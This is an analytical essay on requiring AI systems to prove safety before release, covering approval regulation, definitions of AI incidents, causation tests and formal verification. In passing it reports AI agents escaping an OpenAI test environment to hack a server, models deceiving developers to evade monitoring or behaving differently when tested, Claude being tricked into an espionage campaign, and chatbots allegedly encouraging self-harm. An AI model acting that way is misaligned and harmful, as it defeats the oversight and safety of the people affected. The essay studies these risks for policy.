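# Requiring AI systems to be proven not to cause incidents: feasibility, meaning and cost to innovation

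## The proposal and the argument behind it

A rule of proof before release would bar a company from putting an AI system on the market until it had shown an authority that the system is safe. Most countries already regulate medicines and airliners this way. For most software, the developer decides when it is ready, and courts or regulators deal with any damage afterwards. During 2026, several officials, researchers and campaigners proposed treating the most capable AI models more like medicines. Whether such a rule could keep harm within a fixed limit and still leave room for useful new systems depends on how "harm", "proof" and "system" are defined, and people who call for proof of safety do not always agree on the definitions.

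Kevin Hassett directs the National Economic Council, the White House office that coordinates economic policy. On 6 May 2026 he told Fox Business that the administration was considering an executive order on evaluating advanced models, so that they would be "released to the wild after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug" (Goldman, *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, 2026). The FDA, or Food and Drug Administration, decides whether a medicine may go on sale in the US. Hassett had a fairly narrow danger in mind. He was responding to Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security holes in software, and Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described the aim as protecting business and government networks.

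More than 60 of the president's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked later in May for the review to be compulsory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, points out that the draft order left participation to the companies, so Hassett's comparison never fitted the draft. The voluntary testing order that Trump signed in June disclaims any mandatory licence, and in July the departing White House adviser Sriram Krishnan ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported.

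In October, Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, revived the comparison with drug approval. He said on the podcast *Smart Girl Dumb Questions* that AI companies should have to prove to a federal regulator that their products are safe. Entrepreneur's *He Helped Create Modern AI* quotes him as saying that drug makers must "convince the FDA", which he said costs about $1 billion, and that a process like that "seems like the very least we should have for AI". In a *Guardian* interview quoted in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he was more specific, asking for "very good statistical evidence", given to an independent authority, that a model does more good than harm.

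Hassett and Hinton used the same analogy for rather different demands. Hassett spoke of safety against one kind of danger, while Hinton worries about both misuse and systems that escape human control. Hinton's test in the *Guardian* also requires weighing benefits against harms, which "proven safe" alone does not.

### Approval, burden of proof and timing

Hinton wants a form of approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a detailed scheme for applying it to AI, defines it as a regime in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The paper models its scheme on the FDA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A drug company first studies dose and toxicity, then runs clinical trials that can involve thousands of patients, and then submits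 all the results to a review team, which usually has six to ten months to decide. An aircraft maker agrees on a set of ground and flight tests with the FAA and may sell the design once the agency has verified the results. Both agencies continue to monitor products after approval.

The scheme in *Certified Safe*, applied to AI, would require developers to get authorisation before training a model with more than a set amount of computation. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release, and the developer would propose an experiment to test each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments. The regulator would check the results and either withhold approval or issue a document stating the conditions under which the developer may deploy the model.

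The idea has had support inside the industry. *Certified Safe* cites 2023 testimony to the US Senate in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, backed risk assessment before deployment as part of a licensing regime. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, objects that "AI models are not drugs". The objection has some force. A drug has an intended use, a dose and a group of patients on whom doctors can try it. A general-purpose AI system, which can be used for many tasks its developer never specified, has nothing that corresponds closely to any of these. Aircraft also differ from drugs, however, and approval works for them with quite different tests. An authority could not copy the clinical trial for AI, but some other kind of evidence might do the same job.

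Any such rule has to settle whether the developer or the authority bears the burden of proof, meaning which of them must supply the evidence. The choice affects the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose testers spend three months on a new model and find no serious fault, but have tried only a small part of what users will do with it. The model stays off the market if the developer bears the burden, but goes on sale if the authority does. The standard of proof, meaning how strong the evidence has to be, is a separate matter.

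Who bears the burden of proof is also a separate question from when it must be met, though arguments about AI tend to combine the two. An authority could examine models before release but have the power to stop one only if it found a danger, which would leave the burden with the authority. A liability law could instead let victims sue after an accident and presume the developer at fault unless it proved that it had taken care. The proposal to treat AI like medicines places the burden on the developer and requires it to be met before release, and a person might accept either requirement without the other.

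Rules that act after harm don't require anyone to predict it, and developers of harmless products pay nothing. Their weakness is that somebody must get hurt first. Hinton's example is thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects. He says that releasing it and suing the maker later was the wrong way to find out that it was harmful. No court could compensate anyone for an AI takeover, and Hinton adds that the worst outcomes may leave no chance to respond. If AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance", he told the *Guardian*, in a passage that Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’* reproduces.

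The thalidomide case is strong evidence that suing afterwards can fail badly. It is weaker evidence for requiring prior approval of everything, because prior approval also goes wrong, and less visibly. Journalists can interview the victims of a false approval, which lets in a system that does unacceptable harm. But after a false refusal, which keeps out a system whose benefits outweigh its harms, the people it would have helped rarely learn that they lost anything.

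In *Between Permission and Protection* (2025), the legal scholars Larouche and Yu call an approach protective if it requires evidence of a positive effect on society before an invention spreads, as with pharmaceuticals, and permissive if it lets inventions spread without prior examination, as in the digital sector. They argue that each approach has become part of its sector's "innovation culture". AI companies developed in the digital sector, which helps to explain why a requirement that a pharmacologist would consider a normal precaution can seem prohibitive to a software engineer.

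### Bounded innovation and its neighbours

Bounded innovation is innovation that remains free so long as the harm it causes stays below a stated limit. The phrase seems to have no settled meaning in the literature. The essay *Bounded AI might be viable* uses "bounded AI" for systems confined to a domain within which people can reliably reason about their effects. In research summarised by MIT Sloan, a company's AI projects belong in a zone between a governance "ceiling", above which controls cause bottlenecks, and a "floor", below which the company runs too much risk. Bounded innovation restricts only the outcome, whereas bounded AI restricts how engineers design a system and the MIT zone concerns how managers supervise projects.

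Under this definition, the limit could apply to each system or to all of them together. An incident here is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. Suppose every approved system has a 1% chance per year of a serious incident, and the chances are independent. With one system on the market, the yearly chance of at least one serious incident is 1%. With fifty, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. If an authority held each system to the same fixed limit, the total risk would therefore rise as more systems were approved. To keep the total at 1% with fifty systems, the authority would have to limit each one to about 0.02%, and lower that figure whenever another system was added. Someone who promises innovation "within a fixed limit on harm" should say whether the limit applies to each system or to the total.

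The best-known rival is permissionless innovation, which the policy analyst Adam Thierer has defended for years. He and his co-authors argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* that developers should be allowed to proceed unless somebody makes a compelling case that an invention will bring serious harm. This position allows for some rules but places the burden of proof on the objector, whereas approval regulation places it on the developer. Bounded innovation sets a limit on total harm without specifying who bears the burden of proof. A government could enforce that limit through prior approval or through liability heavy enough to keep harm below it, so a defender of permissionless innovation could accept the limit and still reject prior approval.

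Thierer usually targets the precautionary principle. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he describes it as the view that society should curtail or forbid innovations until their creators prove that they will not cause "any theoretical harms". This is a very strong version. The weak form, which the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development adopted in 1992, holds that where a threat is serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. A government can accept this and still leave the burden of proof with the authority. Strong forms move the burden to whoever wants to go ahead. The Wingspread statement, from a 1998 conference in Wisconsin, is usually counted as a strong form, and Thierer treats it as the classic formulation. However, it covers threats of harm to health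 or the environment, not every harm that somebody can imagine.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein argued that strong forms of the precautionary principle run into difficulty because refusing a technology can also do harm. A hospital that goes without a good diagnostic system misses some cancers, and nobody can prove in advance that keeping the system out will hurt no one. Applied evenly, the strong principle forbids refusing the technology as well as releasing it. Weak forms avoid this problem because they leave room to compare the risks on each side. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, a decision-theoretic paper on AI, therefore tries to reconcile only the weak forms of the two principles, and connects the result to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under supervision. Bounded innovation is compatible with weak precaution, and also with a strong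 form if the developer has to prove only that harm will stay under the limit. It is not compatible with the version that Thierer attacks, which sets the limit at zero.

### The argument in four premises

Supporters rarely spell out why proof before release should deliver both safety and innovation. A reconstruction needs at least four premises.

Premise 1: One can define incidents so that it is possible to say, of a given system, whether it caused one.

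Premise 2: A developer can show before release, to a stated standard, that a given system will not cause incidents.

The third premise is that the system the authority approves is the same one that later acts, and that serious harm does not arise before approval or outside the approval process.

Premise 4: Enough useful systems pass, and pass soon enough, for innovation to continue.

Conclusion: A rule of proof before release lets innovation continue within a fixed limit on harm.

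Without premise 1, the developer does not know what it has to prove, and the authority cannot tell afterwards whether an approval was a mistake. If a swindler drafts his letters with a chatbot, finds his victims with a search engine and moves the money through a bank, all three contribute to the loss, but it is far from obvious whether the chatbot caused it in the sense the rule requires.

Public argument relies mostly on premise 2. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained in July that under the voluntary American reviews "no one knows what would make them safe enough to release". Cato is hostile to vetting in general, but its complaint should still trouble supporters, because a developer cannot meet a standard that nobody has stated.

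Premise 3 is easy to overlook because a pill does not change after approval, whereas an AI model becomes part of a larger product, with tools and permissions that its examiners may never have seen. Rob van der Veer, a software security specialist whom Goldman quotes, favours testing models but warns that they "will remain fragile, no matter how much we test them", and tells engineers to design the surrounding system as if the model could fail. Harm can also occur before release, when an approval required only at the point of sale would not yet apply. In 2026 a group of AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test environment and hacked into a server of the company Hugging Face.

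Hinton's billion dollars can be used to argue both for and against premise 4. *Certified Safe* expected the largest training runs to cost about that much by 2027, so a frontier developer (a maker of the most capable general-purpose models) might be able to afford the expense, but a university laboratory could not. *Certified Safe* would spare smaller developers by exempting models below a threshold of computation, on the assumption that only the largest models pose large-scale risks.

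The same work, which favours approval regulation, lists five obstacles to it: deployment without permission, including inside the developer's own company; the difficulty of listing every requirement; the difficulty of devising reliable experiments for each one; the possibility that a computation threshold sorts models badly; and the cost to American innovation. These obstacles are close to the four premises, and the overlap carries some weight because it comes from a supporter of approval regulation.

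Making one premise easier to defend can also make another harder to defend. A broad definition of an incident covers more of what people fear but gives the developer more to prove. Requiring fresh approval after every change to a model would help ensure that the system in use is the one that was approved, but it would cause delay. The argument therefore works only if all four premises hold at once, with the same definition of an incident and the same standard of proof.

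### What "proven not to cause incidents" could mean

The literal reading requires a developer to prove that its system will cause no incidents at all, while the moderate reading requires proof that the risk is below a stated threshold. A chatbot that holds 100 million conversations a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to harm, would cause about 36 incidents a year. Although very safe, it would fail the literal requirement. It might comfortably meet the moderate one, depending on how bad the incidents were.

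The drug analogy points to the moderate reading of "proven safe", though the phrase alone may suggest a stricter one. The FDA approves medicines with known side effects, including occasionally fatal ones, if the benefit to patients justifies them. Hinton's request for statistical evidence of more good than harm also allows some harm, but unlike a fixed threshold, it allows more harm as the benefit grows. A system that cured a common cancer and caused a thousand serious accidents a year could pass Hinton's test but exceed a fixed limit on harm. A useless but nearly harmless system would fail his test but stay within the limit. Bounded innovation in the strict sense therefore requires a fixed threshold, perhaps with a test of benefit added.

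The literal reading still deserves to be taken seriously. Hinton told the *Guardian* that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. Most people would accept only a far lower chance of human extinction. As the possible harm becomes more terrible and irreversible, any sensible threshold gets closer to zero, and the moderate reading gets closer to the literal one. A single rule might therefore have to tolerate a low, steady rate of small incidents from a system while requiring near certainty that the same system will never cause a catastrophe.

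## What counts as an incident, and when an AI system has caused one

A rule that tolerates small incidents and forbids catastrophes needs a definition of each. Several governments and international bodies have written definitions, mostly to settle which events a company has to report, but their definitions differ considerably. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what an AI incident is. Premise 1 also requires a way to tell whether a given system caused an event, which is harder than listing the events that count as incidents.

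### Four definitions

The broadest definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts any harm to which an AI system's development, use or malfunction "directly or indirectly leads". The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. Health includes mental health, property includes money, and use includes deliberate misuse. Because development counts, a developer can cause an incident before it sells anything, for example by infringing copyright during training, and the Hugging Face break-in of 2026 would probably qualify. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm of one of the other kinds. The OECD classes a near miss as a hazard, whereas Wei and Heim count it as an incident.

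The EU's AI Act defines only serious incidents. Under Article 3(49), these are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) narrows this definition for high-risk systems, which are the ones subject to Article 73's reporting duty. Breaches of rights count only if they are significant and large in scale. A disruption is irreversible if, for instance, engineers must rebuild physical infrastructure or nobody can restore essential records. A day-long power cut that hurt no one would fall outside the definition.

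California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) concerns frontier models and much larger events. One form of "critical safety incident" is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), also counts. So does a case the OECD would call a hazard, in which nobody gets hurt but a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows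 a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The American rule for medical devices is much older than any of these. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer must report when its device may have "caused or contributed to" a death or serious injury. The phrase covers any case in which the device was or may have been a factor, including cases of user error. Manufacturers must also report a harmless malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone.

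The table applies each definition to the same five events, leaving aside some limits on which companies must report.

| Event | OECD | EU AI Act | SB 53 | US device rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A diagnostic system misses a tumour and the patient dies | Serious incident | Serious incident | Outside | Reportable, even if the user erred |
| An engineer finds a potentially fatal malfunction before it hurts anyone | Hazard | Outside | Outside | Reportable |
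| A swindler uses a chatbot to steal $25 million | Incident | Doubtful; depends partly on whether the misuse was foreseeable | Outside; the loss is too small | Outside |
| A system's error cuts off a city's power for a day, hurting no one | Incident | Outside; the power returns | Outside | Outside |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, without harm | Hazard | Outside | Critical safety incident, if catastrophic risk has materially increased | Outside |

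These differences matter less for reporting than they would for approval, because the authority can collect doubtful cases first and sort them out later. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused or contributed to the event, and a manufacturer need not report if a qualified person, such as a physician or engineer, reasonably concludes that the device played no part. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* makes manufacturers responsible for investigating each event and evaluating its cause. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* requires a report once a provider has established a causal link or its "reasonable likelihood", and after a death, suspicion of a link is enough.

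An authority deciding whether to allow a release needs a narrower definition of an incident than a reporting system does, because a doubtful case could keep a useful product off the market. Even for reporting, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that overly broad or ambiguous requirements can discourage reports or overwhelm the system with poor data. They would initially make reports compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events.

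### What the incident databases count

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue run by a non-profit organisation, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up about 55% from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's separate monitor gathers events from public sources, according to its *Name it to tame it*. ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* gives that monitor's count as 435 for January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* confirms that these are monthly figures.

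The OECD monitor thus recorded more in one month than the AI Incident Database did in all of 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from how each one collects and defines events. The monitor includes hazards as well as incidents, and the OECD put its running total at about 17,629 in September 2026. One entry is a news story about China's minister of state security warning of AI-driven threats, although a warning is not an injury. The AI Incident Database has broad entries too. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) mentions American prisons that use AI to monitor inmates' calls as a notable example.

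Neither count is a rate. Suppose people use AI systems U times in a year, a fraction r of those uses leads to harm, and a fraction p of the harms reaches a database. The database then records

N = U × r × p

incidents. The published figures give only N, while a regulator wants to know r. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025 and p stayed the same, a 55% rise in recorded incidents would mean that harm per use had *fallen* by about 22%. If use and harm both stayed the same and journalists merely reported 55% more of the cases, the same rise would mean nothing about safety. The OECD remarks that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have gone down as a share of all AI news. This doesn't supply the missing rate either, since it divides by news and not by use.

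The value of p is probably low and uneven across incidents. *Risky Artificial Intelligence* (Lupo, 2023) examined three databases, including the AI Incident Database, and found that all of them relied on media coverage and voluntary submissions. A fake video of a president makes the news, but an applicant turned down by a faulty credit model may never learn that a model was involved. Our World in Data notes that counts for past years also change as editors update the AI Incident Database.

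Aviation has better incident data than AI does. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft are reported to the FAA. Since the authorities also know how many flights take place, they can calculate a fairly accurate collision rate. AI incident databases help identify the kinds of harm that occur, and Wei and Heim's examples include a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of a company's code. But an authority could not use these databases to check whether an approved system had stayed within its limit, because it would need the number of uses, a fairly complete record of harms, and a way of deciding which harms the system caused.

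### Three ways to test for a cause

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an event caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The European Commission adopts this test in its draft and applies it to "the harm in its concrete form". Suppose a system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on the reading and the patient is harmed. The misreading is an indirect cause of the harm if the doctor would otherwise have treated the patient correctly, even though the doctor made the final decision.

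The but-for test fails when each of several causes would have been enough to produce the harm on its own. Suppose a hospital orders a biopsy only when two AI systems from different makers both flag a scan. Both miss a tumour, and the patient dies. If either system had flagged the scan, the other's miss would still have prevented the biopsy. Each maker can therefore truthfully say that the patient would have died even if its own product had worked.

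The legal scholar Richard Wright, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, developed a test in the 1980s that handles such cases. It counts something as a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS), where a sufficient set is a group of conditions that actually occurred and together were enough for the harm. In the hospital, the first system's miss and the rule that both systems must agree are together enough to prevent the biopsy, but the rule alone is not. The first system's miss is therefore a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the other system's.

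The requirement that the conditions *actually occurred* matters for AI because substitutes are easy to find. A swindler who writes his letters with one chatbot could often have used another. The but-for test may exclude the chatbot he used as a cause, because the victim would have lost the money anyway, but the NESS test does not exclude it, because the unused chatbot had no part in what happened.

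However, the NESS test also counts very small contributions as causes. Suppose ten factories each release one unit of poison into a river, and five units are enough to kill the fish. Each factory's unit belongs to some set of five that would have been enough. The test therefore counts all ten as causes of the deaths, even though the fish would still have died if any one factory had released nothing.

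Another approach is to compare what people can do with the system and what they could do without it. Researchers often call the difference uplift. Suppose 100 groups attempt a certain cyberattack each year, and ten succeed without a new model but twelve succeed with it. If the model never causes the failure of an attack that would otherwise have succeeded, it adds two successes, so the chance that it made the difference in any given one of the twelve is one in six. That chance exceeds one-half only if the model more than doubles the number of successes. No victim could therefore show from these figures that the model probably made the difference in their own case, and every victim might lose in court even though the model causes two extra successful attacks a year.

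An authority could try to estimate those two extra attacks before release by comparing people who have the model with people who do not, but it would first have to choose a baseline. SB 53 offers a partial one by excluding from catastrophic risk any information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the broad class of models to which frontier models belong). Without that last condition, each developer could point to its competitors' models and argue that its own added nothing. If ten companies released equally dangerous models, all ten could make this argument, and nobody would be responsible for the danger they had created together.

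### A collision, an espionage campaign and a death

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by the company Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, described this sequence in its January 2024 report.

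Whether the taxi "caused the incident" depends on which injuries are meant. It did not cause those from the first collision, but it plainly caused those from the dragging, since she would not have suffered them if it had stayed where it was. The taxi's initial impact with her is less clear. That impact would not have occurred without a car in the lane, so the taxi counts as a cause under the but-for test, but so would a car with a careful human driver who could not stop in time. A fair judgement of the system depends on whether it is compared with an empty road or with a competent driver. Even so, the case is fairly encouraging for premise 1, because vehicles record data from which investigators could reconstruct the events second by second.

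In the second case, people chose to cause the harm. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a small number of cases. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Some outside security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical detail for anyone to check these figures.

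Claude was a cause under the NESS test, because its work was a necessary part of the actual sequence that led to the break-ins. The but-for test gives no clear answer, because state-backed groups broke into networks long before they had Claude, and this one might have reached some of the same victims more slowly without it. Claude probably made the attacks faster and let a small team attack more targets at once, so it is hard to tell whether any particular victim would have escaped without it.

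The legal definitions also differ. The attack fits the Perset and Aranda definition fairly easily if it harmed the victims' property or rights, because misuse counts as use. It almost certainly falls outside SB 53, since Anthropic reported nothing near $1 billion in damage, and the human decision points may amount to meaningful oversight. Oddly, this second reason means that a spy who supervised the model carefully would make its conduct less likely to count as a critical safety incident.

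Lawsuits over chatbots and self-harm are the hardest of the three. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, after her 14-year-old son died. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had misused the product.

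The but-for test requires a judgement about what a troubled teenager would have done without the conversations, which even a complete transcript cannot show. Comparing heavy users with other people might help, but people who are already lonely or distressed may be more likely to confide in chatbots, so a higher rate of self-harm among heavy users would not show that the chatbots caused it. Some courts have traditionally treated suicide as a voluntary act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the chatbot caused the death.

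This doesn't show that the chatbots are harmless. A system might well increase the number of such deaths without anyone being able to say which ones it caused. That possibility is a serious problem for a rule that requires identifying incidents one at a time.

### Why "contribute" is too broad and "malfunction" too narrow

Counting every incident to which a system contributed, meaning that it was one of several causes, would resolve this uncertainty and cover all three cases. But the definition would be too broad, because almost every tool in wide use would also count as having caused incidents.

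In autumn 2020, officials in England used an old spreadsheet format to transfer Covid test results. The format allowed too few rows, so nearly 16,000 positive cases went missing from the contact-tracing system for several days. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later estimated that the delay was associated with more than 1,500 additional deaths. The estimate is open to dispute, but under the device rule's wording the spreadsheet program "may have been a factor", and user error is no defence. Its developer could not have proved before release that nobody would use it this way. If contribution in this sense barred approval, the spreadsheet program would fail even if only deaths counted as incidents. Email, search engines and probably the telephone would also fail if lesser harms counted.

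A rule could instead count only malfunctions, in which the system fails to do what its maker intended and no human deliberately chooses the harm. Spreadsheets would then mostly pass, but so would a model that helped a terrorist as he asked. Hassett worried about Mythos because it worked well, and a rule limited to malfunctions would not cover that danger.

### How far the law can help

Defenders of the proposal can reply that courts deal with such problems every day. An accident can have many causes, including the victim's decision to leave the house, and judges don't need to count them all. They ask which harms were foreseeable, ignore very small contributions, and attribute the harm to a party that failed to take proper care. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American accident law, limits liability to harms of the kind that made the conduct wrongful, and excludes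 trivial contributions when several causes would each have sufficed. On this approach, whoever chose the wrong format is chiefly responsible for the missing Covid results.

This is a good reply, and the regulatory definitions already include parts of it. The European Commission would limit causation to a system's intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse", excluding harm from wrong, unexpected use. SB 53 sets a high threshold and requires a material contribution, though it does not define "material contribution". Together these limits exclude the spreadsheet without exempting all misuse.

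But they work less well before release. A court judges one past event, with evidence and arguments from two parties, whereas an authority must consider every use people might make of the system. Foreseeability narrows the inquiry for a scalpel, which has only a few likely misuses. It helps much less with a general-purpose AI system, because anyone can foresee that some users will attempt fraud, hacking and harassment, even if nobody can foresee the details.

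Severity thresholds carry over more easily, because an authority can list in advance the disasters it cares about. But they miss harms that build up gradually. If swindlers used one model in 200,000 separate frauds of $10,000 each, the total loss would be $2 billion, twice the figure in SB 53, though each fraud would fall far below that figure. Perset and Aranda accept that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. An authority that did the same would again need a reliable count of small incidents, which the existing databases cannot provide.

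If an incident counts only when a developer is responsible for the harm, the developer has something different to prove. Outside strict product liability, a developer is usually responsible for a harm only if a careful developer would have prevented it. The developer would then have to prove that it had taken reasonable care, not that its system would cause no incidents. This might be a sensible requirement, but it would not by itself keep harm within a fixed limit, because a carefully built system can still do a great deal of damage.

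Premise 1 is probably defensible in a more limited form. A rule could list a few severe harms, cover both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and cap how far a system may raise the yearly probability of those harms above what it would be if people had no foundation models. A developer would then know what it had to prove. But the authority could seldom tell from a single disaster whether its approval had been a mistake. If it had accepted a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster and one occurred in the first year, the estimate might have been much too low, or it might have been right and the disaster bad luck.

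## Mathematical proof that a system is safe

Premise 2 requires a developer to show before release that its system will not cause incidents. A mathematical proof would be the strongest way to show this. For decades, engineers have proved mathematically that real products, mostly computer chips, railway signals and small pieces of critical software, meet precisely written requirements. This method, called formal verification, works very well for some systems. Whether it could work for a chatbot depends largely on whether anyone can write the requirement.

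### A speed limiter and an operating system

To verify a system formally, engineers write a mathematical model of it and a specification, which states the requirement precisely. They then prove, in enough detail for a computer to check every step, that anything fitting the model meets the specification.

Suppose a warehouse cart must never exceed 10 km/h. Once a second, its controller reads the speed v and changes it by an amount u. Slopes and bumps change it by a further amount d, which is at most 0.5 km/h in either direction. The model is therefore

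v_next = v + u + d, with −0.5 ≤ d ≤ 0.5.

The specification is that the speed v never exceeds 10. The controller sets u to 2 or to 9.5 − v, whichever is smaller. Since u is never more than 9.5 − v, the next speed is at most v + (9.5 − v) + 0.5, which is 10, whatever the current speed is. The cart starts at rest, so its speed stays within the limit for as long as it runs.

This proof covers every sequence of slopes and bumps, whereas testing covers only the sequences tried. But it guarantees that a real cart stays within the speed limit only if the model is accurate. If a steep ramp adds 0.8 km/h in one second, the cart can reach 10.3 km/h. If the sensor reads 1 km/h too low, the cart can reach 11 km/h. Neither case disproves the theorem, which assumes gentle ramps and an accurate sensor. A cart that meets the specification can still run somebody over at 9 km/h, because the specification limits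 only speed.

The best-known large example is seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls memory and decides which programs may communicate. Gerwin Klein and his colleagues in Australia announced in 2009 that they had proved that seL4's code does only what its specification allows. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof is about 200,000 lines long. Designing and writing the kernel took about two person-years, while the proof took about 20, including work on tools and methods. At the same rate per line, a proof for a kernel the size of Linux, which has more than 30 million lines, would take roughly 70,000 person-years.

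In a project run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, one of which was a crewed helicopter. Nora Ammann recounts this in *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 plan for a British research programme. However, Klein's team had to assume that the hardware worked correctly, and the kernel's proofs do not cover timing. The proofs therefore could not rule out Spectre, a type of attack disclosed in 2018 in which a program infers secrets from how long a processor takes to do things.

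### Guaranteed-safe AI

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending this method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. They argued that people could model physical, digital and even social systems precisely enough to define limits on what an AI may do. The AI would supply a proof that each action it recommended was safe, and other machinery would block any action without one, so nobody would have to understand how the AI worked.

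In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark explained that by "provable" he meant that the laws of physics would make the harm impossible, not just that a judge would be persuaded. He also described a small demonstration in which he and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to extract the learned algorithm as ordinary program code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those absent from the training data. Addition is an unusually favourable case, because everyone already agrees on what a correct answer is.

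A year later, a broader group that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell set out the general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). The framework has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. In the cart example, the world model is the equation for the next speed, including the limit on d.

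Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The scale for world models runs from having no model, through simulators that nobody can inspect, to models that experts have fully audited or derived from physical law. The scale for specifications runs from the intuitions of human judges to a complete formal account of everything people might want in every context. The verifier could prove an upper limit on the probability that the system breaks the specification instead of proving that it never will, so this approach would fit the moderate reading of "proven safe" as well as the literal one.

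Their paper is also directly relevant to approval regulation, because it argues that developers should have to demonstrate such guarantees above some level of risk or capability. Its case against relying on tests alone is fairly strong. Testers examined ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within a day. Tests also cannot easily rule out that a system recognises when it is being tested and behaves differently afterwards.

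### The programme changes course

The largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds speculative research, started it in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the lead author of the framework. The programme originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a verified "gatekeeper" that checks each output.

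ARIA has since dropped most of that aim. In its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he had cancelled a planned competition for a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because frontier models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought they would gain many of the abilities he wanted anyway. Ammann, who succeeded him as director, adds that the programme moved £18 million to software tools for proof, and that international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency also dropped a second round of applications to physical systems, because events had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous models might not become openly available.

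By late 2026, ARIA was instead spending £22 million on eight projects in which AI helps write proofs about software and hardware. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices.

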